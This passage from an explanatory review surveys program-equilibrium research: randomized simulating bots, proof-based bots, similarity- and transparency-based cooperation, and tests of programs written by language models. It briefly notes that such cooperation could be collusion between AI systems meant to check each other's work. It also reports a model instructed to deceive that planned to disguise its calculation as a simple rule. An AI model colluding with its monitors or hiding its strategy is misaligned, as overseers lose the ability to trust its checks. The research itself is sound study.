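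Also, a better search order helps only when there is a proof to find. Against DefectBot, DUPOC would still have to try every text up to its budget before giving up. Its designer could let it stop as soon as it proves that the opponent defects, but that doesn't help against CUPOD, which cooperates without a proof that DUPOC can find. So the reply makes cooperation between known programs look practical, but it doesn't yet do the same for running DUPOC against arbitrary programs. Nobody has reported the demonstration that Critch and colleagues proposed, and the Lean results don't replace it.

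In September 2026, Levine posed an open problem about proof length. Suppose S proves □P → P in k symbols, with no limit on the length of the proof that □ refers to. By the ordinary Löb theorem, S also proves P. Levine asks for the smallest upper bound on the length of the shortest proof of P, in terms of k and the length of P. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would give a proof length sufficient for cooperation, rather than showing only that cooperation is possible.

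For programs, Levine asks for an explicit budget above which two FairBots cooperate in a particular proof system. Calculating it would use the corrected version of Critch's argument, which would first require establishing the growth condition inside that system. Levine also suggests starting by writing a bounded proof search for a weak system, giving it two specific programs, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this experiment with longer programs would show whether the required budget grows polynomially with code length.

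## Programs that simulate or only partly see each other, from 2019

Searching for proofs can take far too long, but two simple programs that instead run each other and copy the result never stop. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld showed that adding a small element of chance ends this loop.

### A small chance of cooperating at once

```
ε-grounded FairBot, given the opponent's text:
    with probability ε, return C
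    otherwise, run the opponent on my own text and return the result
```

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) use ε = 0.01 as their example in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. When two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on, but each run has a 1% chance of returning C without starting another. The probability that the chain continues past n runs is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 runs and less than 0.005% for 1,000. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, after 100 runs on average. The last run returns C and each earlier run returns the same as the run it started, so the two copies always cooperate, however long the chain is.

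A player who submits "return D" instead gets 3 with probability ε and otherwise 0, an average of 3ε. This is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is below ⅔. Partial defection doesn't pay either. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so the opponent averages

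3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

When ε is below ⅔, this is highest at q = 1, where it equals 2. Two copies are therefore a program equilibrium.

Unlike the original FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable, because it loses an average of ε against DefectBot. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chain longer. With ε = 0.001, two copies need an average of 1,000 runs.

Randomness also resolves the conflict when a copier meets an opposer. Suppose the opposer runs ε-grounded FairBot and returns the opposite action, and let a be the probability that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. Then a = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − a), so a = 1/(2 − ε). With ε = 0.01, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability 0.5025 and the opposer with probability 0.4975. A reflective oracle also resolves such conflicts by answering at random, but here two ordinary programs need only a source of random numbers.

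### Simulation against proof

Players who don't know each other may choose different methods. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) asked whether a program that simulates its opponent (ε-grounded FairBot) cooperates with one that searches for proofs (DUPOC). The note sets aside limits on proof length. Let E be the sentence "ε-grounded FairBot returns C against DUPOC".

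1. If E has a proof, DUPOC finds it and returns C.
2. If DUPOC returns C, then E is true, because ε-grounded FairBot returns C whether it acts at once or copies DUPOC.
3. PA can verify both steps, so PA ⊢ □E → E. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ E.

DUPOC therefore finds a proof, and both programs cooperate. PA has no built-in way to describe chance, so Oesterheld treats the random choices as a string of bits that the program receives as input. If ε is ⅛, for example, the program cooperates at once when the first three bits are all 0. Step 2 then holds for every string, whether or not it starts with three 0s.

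The result for CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem. CIMCIC looks for a proof of "if I return C, the opponent returns C", and against ε-grounded FairBot that statement follows directly from the opponent's code, as in step 2.

PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with it. Oesterheld's version instead requires the opponent to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, and it cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. When ε is 0.01, this version cooperates if θ is 0.95 but defects if θ is 0.995.

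With these limits on ε and θ, any two of the four programs cooperate, and every such pair is an equilibrium, but CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. The choice between proof and simulation therefore matters less than it might seem, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. Simulation has the practical advantage of working on programs nobody understands. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, whose output may be easy to compute but impossible to prove anything about.

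### More players and shared random numbers

The chain of runs resembles a repeated game. The innermost run is the first round, and each outer run responds to the round before it. Oesterheld's 2019 method allows responses other than copying, but a program receives only its opponent's last action and can run only one opponent.

Suppose there are three players and each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε. Each run then starts an average of 2 − 2ε new runs. With ε = 0.01 this is 1.98, so the tenth level averages more than 900 runs, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues call this a "hydra of simulations".

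Running one opponent at random keeps the process finite but can leave out necessary information. In their example, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of the other two and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. Player 2's payoff from defecting depends on how the others respond:

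| Response to player 2's defection | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 11 |
| Only player 1 punishes, by taking 3 | 8 |
| Only player 3 punishes, by defecting | 8 |
| Both punish | 5 |

Only joint punishment brings player 2's payoff below 6. But if player 1 runs player 2's program and sees it defect, that defection might be punishment for an earlier one by player 3, so player 1 doesn't know which of them to punish.

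Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program works as follows:

1. Read the shared sequence until a number below ε appears, and let T be how many numbers came before it.
2. If T is 0, take an opening action.
3. Otherwise, run all the players' programs on shortened versions of the sequence, with enough numbers removed from the start to give values of T from 0 up to one less than the current value.
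4. Respond to the full history of actions that these runs produce.

Each nested run has a smaller T than the run containing it, so the nesting is at most T levels deep. The history shows who defected first. A program can't determine from its sequence whether its run is real or simulated, just as players in a repeated game may not know which round is the last.

With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their threat point. This nearly matches Tennenholtz's result from comparing program texts, but doesn't require identical code. The programs halt with probability 1 but may be slow. With three players, a program that never stores a result starts 4ᵀ − 1 runs in total, and T averages 99 when ε is 0.01.

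If each program has its own random numbers, the programs may be at different steps when they act. Cooper and colleagues prove a similar theorem for this case, but only for games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. These games include the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here and their three-player example. In general, simulation without shared randomness can't sustain every outcome that text comparison can. Exactly which outcomes it can sustain is an open question.

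### One number in place of the code

All these programs have full access to each other's code, which is rare in practice. Full access also works poorly for neural networks, because a network that reads another of the same size needs an input as large as itself. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program instead receives a single number that measures how much the two programs differ. A mediator might supply this number, or the players might learn that their programs came from the same code base.

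In the simplest example, each player submits a threshold. Each player's program receives a number equal to the distance between the two thresholds plus some noise, and cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. The noise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently for each program. If the thresholds are ½ and ¾, the distance is ¼. The first program then cooperates when its noise is at most ¼, which has probability ¼, and the second cooperates when its noise is at most ½, which has probability ½.

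If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. A player who wants to defect more often has to lower their threshold, but this also makes the two programs less similar. Lowering it to 0.9 makes that player's program defect 20% of the time and the opponent's 10% of the time. The player gains 0.2 by cooperating less but loses 0.3 because the opponent cooperates less, so the player ends up worse off.

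Both players choosing 1 is therefore an equilibrium, but so is any other pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1. If both choose 0.4, for instance, each program cooperates only 40% of the time. Two programs that never cooperate are also in equilibrium.

A single number measuring the difference between the programs can, if the measure is suitable, support any agreement that gives each player at least their threat point. The proof uses a measure that is 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 if either deviates. This is essentially CliqueBot's test, except that the comparison happens outside the programs. This measure also permits lopsided agreements. More natural measures rule these out in symmetric games like the prisoner's dilemma, because the best equilibrium under those measures is unique and gives both players the same payoff. Similarity therefore helps players agree on what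 to do, unlike full access to source code.

Learning to cooperate this way is harder. When two networks started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended up defecting. They reached partly cooperative equilibria only after being trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random programs.

### Cooperation by gradual adjustment

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, work out when this kind of gradual learning leads to cooperation. Each player chooses a number θ between −5 and 5, and player 1 cooperates with probability

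σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and γ measures how strongly each player's behavior depends on the other's number. Player 2's rule is the same with the two numbers exchanged. Each player repeatedly adjusts their number in whichever direction increases their own payoff.

Suppose both numbers start near 0, where each player cooperates about half the time. A small increase in θ₁ raises player 1's probability of cooperating, and raises player 2's by γ times as much. With the payoffs used here, player 1 loses 1 for each unit of their own added cooperation and gains 3γ from player 2's. Increasing θ₁ therefore raises player 1's payoff when γ is above ⅓. Todorov and colleagues derive a general formula for this threshold, which is 3/7 for their own payoffs. In simulations of four games, with 20 random starts for each value of γ, learning switched from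 defection to cooperation at values of γ close to those predicted.

Learning can also stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium. With γ = 0.7, both numbers can rise to 5, where both players almost always cooperate. But if player 1 then lowers its number to −5, it cooperates only about 18% of the time, while player 2 still cooperates about 82% of the time. Small adjustments don't reveal that this large change is profitable. With γ = 1.5, the same change would cut player 2's cooperation to about 8%, and the cooperative point is an equilibrium.

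In most of these experiments, γ is part of the rules, so a player can't choose to ignore the opponent. Todorov and colleagues also let neural networks learn how much to depend on each other. The networks learned to cooperate if they started out strongly dependent, but not reliably if they started with no dependence. So the model explains how dependence can lead selfish learners to cooperate, but not how they would come to depend on each other.

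### How much the programs have to know

Duclaux and colleagues directly vary how much information programs receive about their opponents. Each program receives a probability for each program the opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is at least a fixed level, called its caution. If the total is 0.75, a program with caution 0.7 cooperates and one with caution 0.8 defects. DUPOC becomes exploitable in this setting because it may mistake a defector for a cooperator.

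The experiments use eight programs:

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always |
| DefectBot | never |
| TitForTatBot | if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | if the opponent defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | if the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or a simple copier |
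| DUPOC | if it proves that the opponent cooperates with it |
| CUPOD | unless it proves that the opponent defects against it |

Transparency is the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the information removes. At 0 the program learns nothing, and at 1 it knows which of the eight programs it faces. Programs that act alike are hard to tell apart in one set of experiments, while in the other it is programs with similar code that are hard to tell apart.

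In the first set, with caution at 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but a fully cooperative one also appears, and every simulated population reaches it. The jump is sudden because a program switches its action when the probabilities cross the level of caution.

More cautious programs need more information. These are the lowest transparencies that allow full cooperation:

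| Caution | Similar behavior is hard to tell apart | Similar code is hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Below these levels, populations nearly always end in defection, except in three narrow ranges in the first set, where they cycle without settling and cooperate about 20% of the time.

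The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs, since transparency measures uncertainty about which of these eight the opponent is. Duclaux and colleagues tested other libraries only at full transparency. Every simulated population reached full cooperation with the libraries of seven and twelve programs, as with these eight, but only 97.5% did with the library of ten. That library includes a program that defects against DUPOC and cooperates with every other program, including DefectBot, so DefectBot scores 3 against it and DUPOC scores 0. The thresholds also depend on the assumption that proofs that a search has failed are too long to find. If such proofs can be found, cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at high levels of caution it also appears in separate ranges of low transparency.

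A more general theorem covers games in which each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they like. In equilibria where players don't randomize between programs, the possible outcomes are exactly those of the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, testing an opponent's program on sample inputs doesn't help players cooperate if the program can distinguish the tests from the real game.

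Such cooperation may be collusion, for instance between AI systems meant to check each other's work or, as Conitzer and Oesterheld note, between pricing algorithms meant to compete.

### Programs written by language models

In all this work, people designed the programs or the rules for learning them. The December 2025 paper *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested what programs language models write when they play such games.

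A preliminary test checked whether models can understand a strategy from its code. The models read 239 Python programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't relying mainly on descriptive names. But the opponent's moves were fixed, so the test involved no mutual dependence.

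In the main experiment, two agents using the model Kimi K2 played ten matches, and the researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing. Before each match, each agent saw its opponent's previous program, described a strategy in words and turned it into Python. The new programs, which received each other's current code, then played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, or a game of collecting coins on a grid. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively and some to use deception where it helped.

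The programs used their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterward. The agents still responded to each other, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified only 9.9% of the later strategies as developed independently of the opponent's previous program. The language model did most of the reasoning about the opponent between matches, while the programs it wrote increasingly relied on the history of moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler, and many were variants of tit for tat.

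One program in the coin game comes closer to simulation. For each of its possible moves, it calculates the opponent's reply, then chooses the move with the best result. The program receives the opponent's current code but never reads it. It uses a rule that the model worked out from the previous match and wrote into the program, so its prediction would have been wrong if the opponent had changed its rule. The model had instructions to deceive, and it planned to disguise the calculation as a simple rule.

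In another experiment, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Over ten runs of 20 rounds each, these programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the programs were matching patterns rather than reasoning about what the opponent would do. The prompt recommended searching for keywords, counting how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear, and perhaps cooperating with very short programs. A defector could pass such tests by being very short, like "Return D", or by repeating the word "COOPERATE" in its code. Howard's green-beard problem also applies here, because the programs test for signs of cooperation that a defector can copy. The prompt also suggested tit for tat as a fallback, which would keep two programs cooperating once they had started, whatever their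 code looked like.

None of the programs the paper describes runs its opponent's code or proves anything about it. This may reflect the task as much as the models' abilities, since tit for tat works well over ten rounds without access to code. The models were also from 2025. The newer models that worked on the Lean proofs for Duclaux and colleagues did prove things about such programs, but they were analyzing programs that people had designed rather than writing their own to play.
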